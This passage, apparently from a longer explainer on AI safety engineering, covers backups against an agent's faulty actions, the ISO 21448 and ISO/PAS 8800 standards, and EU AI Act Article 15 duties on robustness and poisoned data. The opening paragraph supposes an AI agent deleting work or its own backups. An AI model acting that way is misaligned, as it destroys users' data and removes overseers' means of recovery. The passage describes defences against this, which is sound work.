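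Backups limit the damage from faulty actions that other safeguards fail to stop, though they can't undo a sent email or a payment. With a backup every six hours, a deletion destroys at most six hours of work. The agent must not be able to delete the backups, and someone has to practise restoring them, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

### What standards and the law require

For cars, the most relevant standard is ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a flipped bit. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from the known ones, test for unknown ones, and keep watching for new ones after the cars are on the road. The company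 sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. The Cruise manoeuvre is the kind of hazard the standard is meant for, since the software carried out its planned response to a situation it had misjudged.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. A developer following it sets safety requirements for the AI component, uses suitable training and test data, analyzes how the component's errors could cause harm, and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding, and neither sets a maximum error rate for a network.

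Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets general legal requirements for high-risk systems. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Developers must also take appropriate measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. A developer could cite adversarial training, a monitor or a second sensor as evidence of compliance, and an inspector would have to judge whether it was enough.

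The Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts on 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft remain largely under their own safety laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The high-risk list includes software that triages emergency patients but not a shop's product ranking. Until December 2027, a hospital that wants to know whether two hedging words can reverse a triage program's advice will have to ask the supplier for that test or run it itself.
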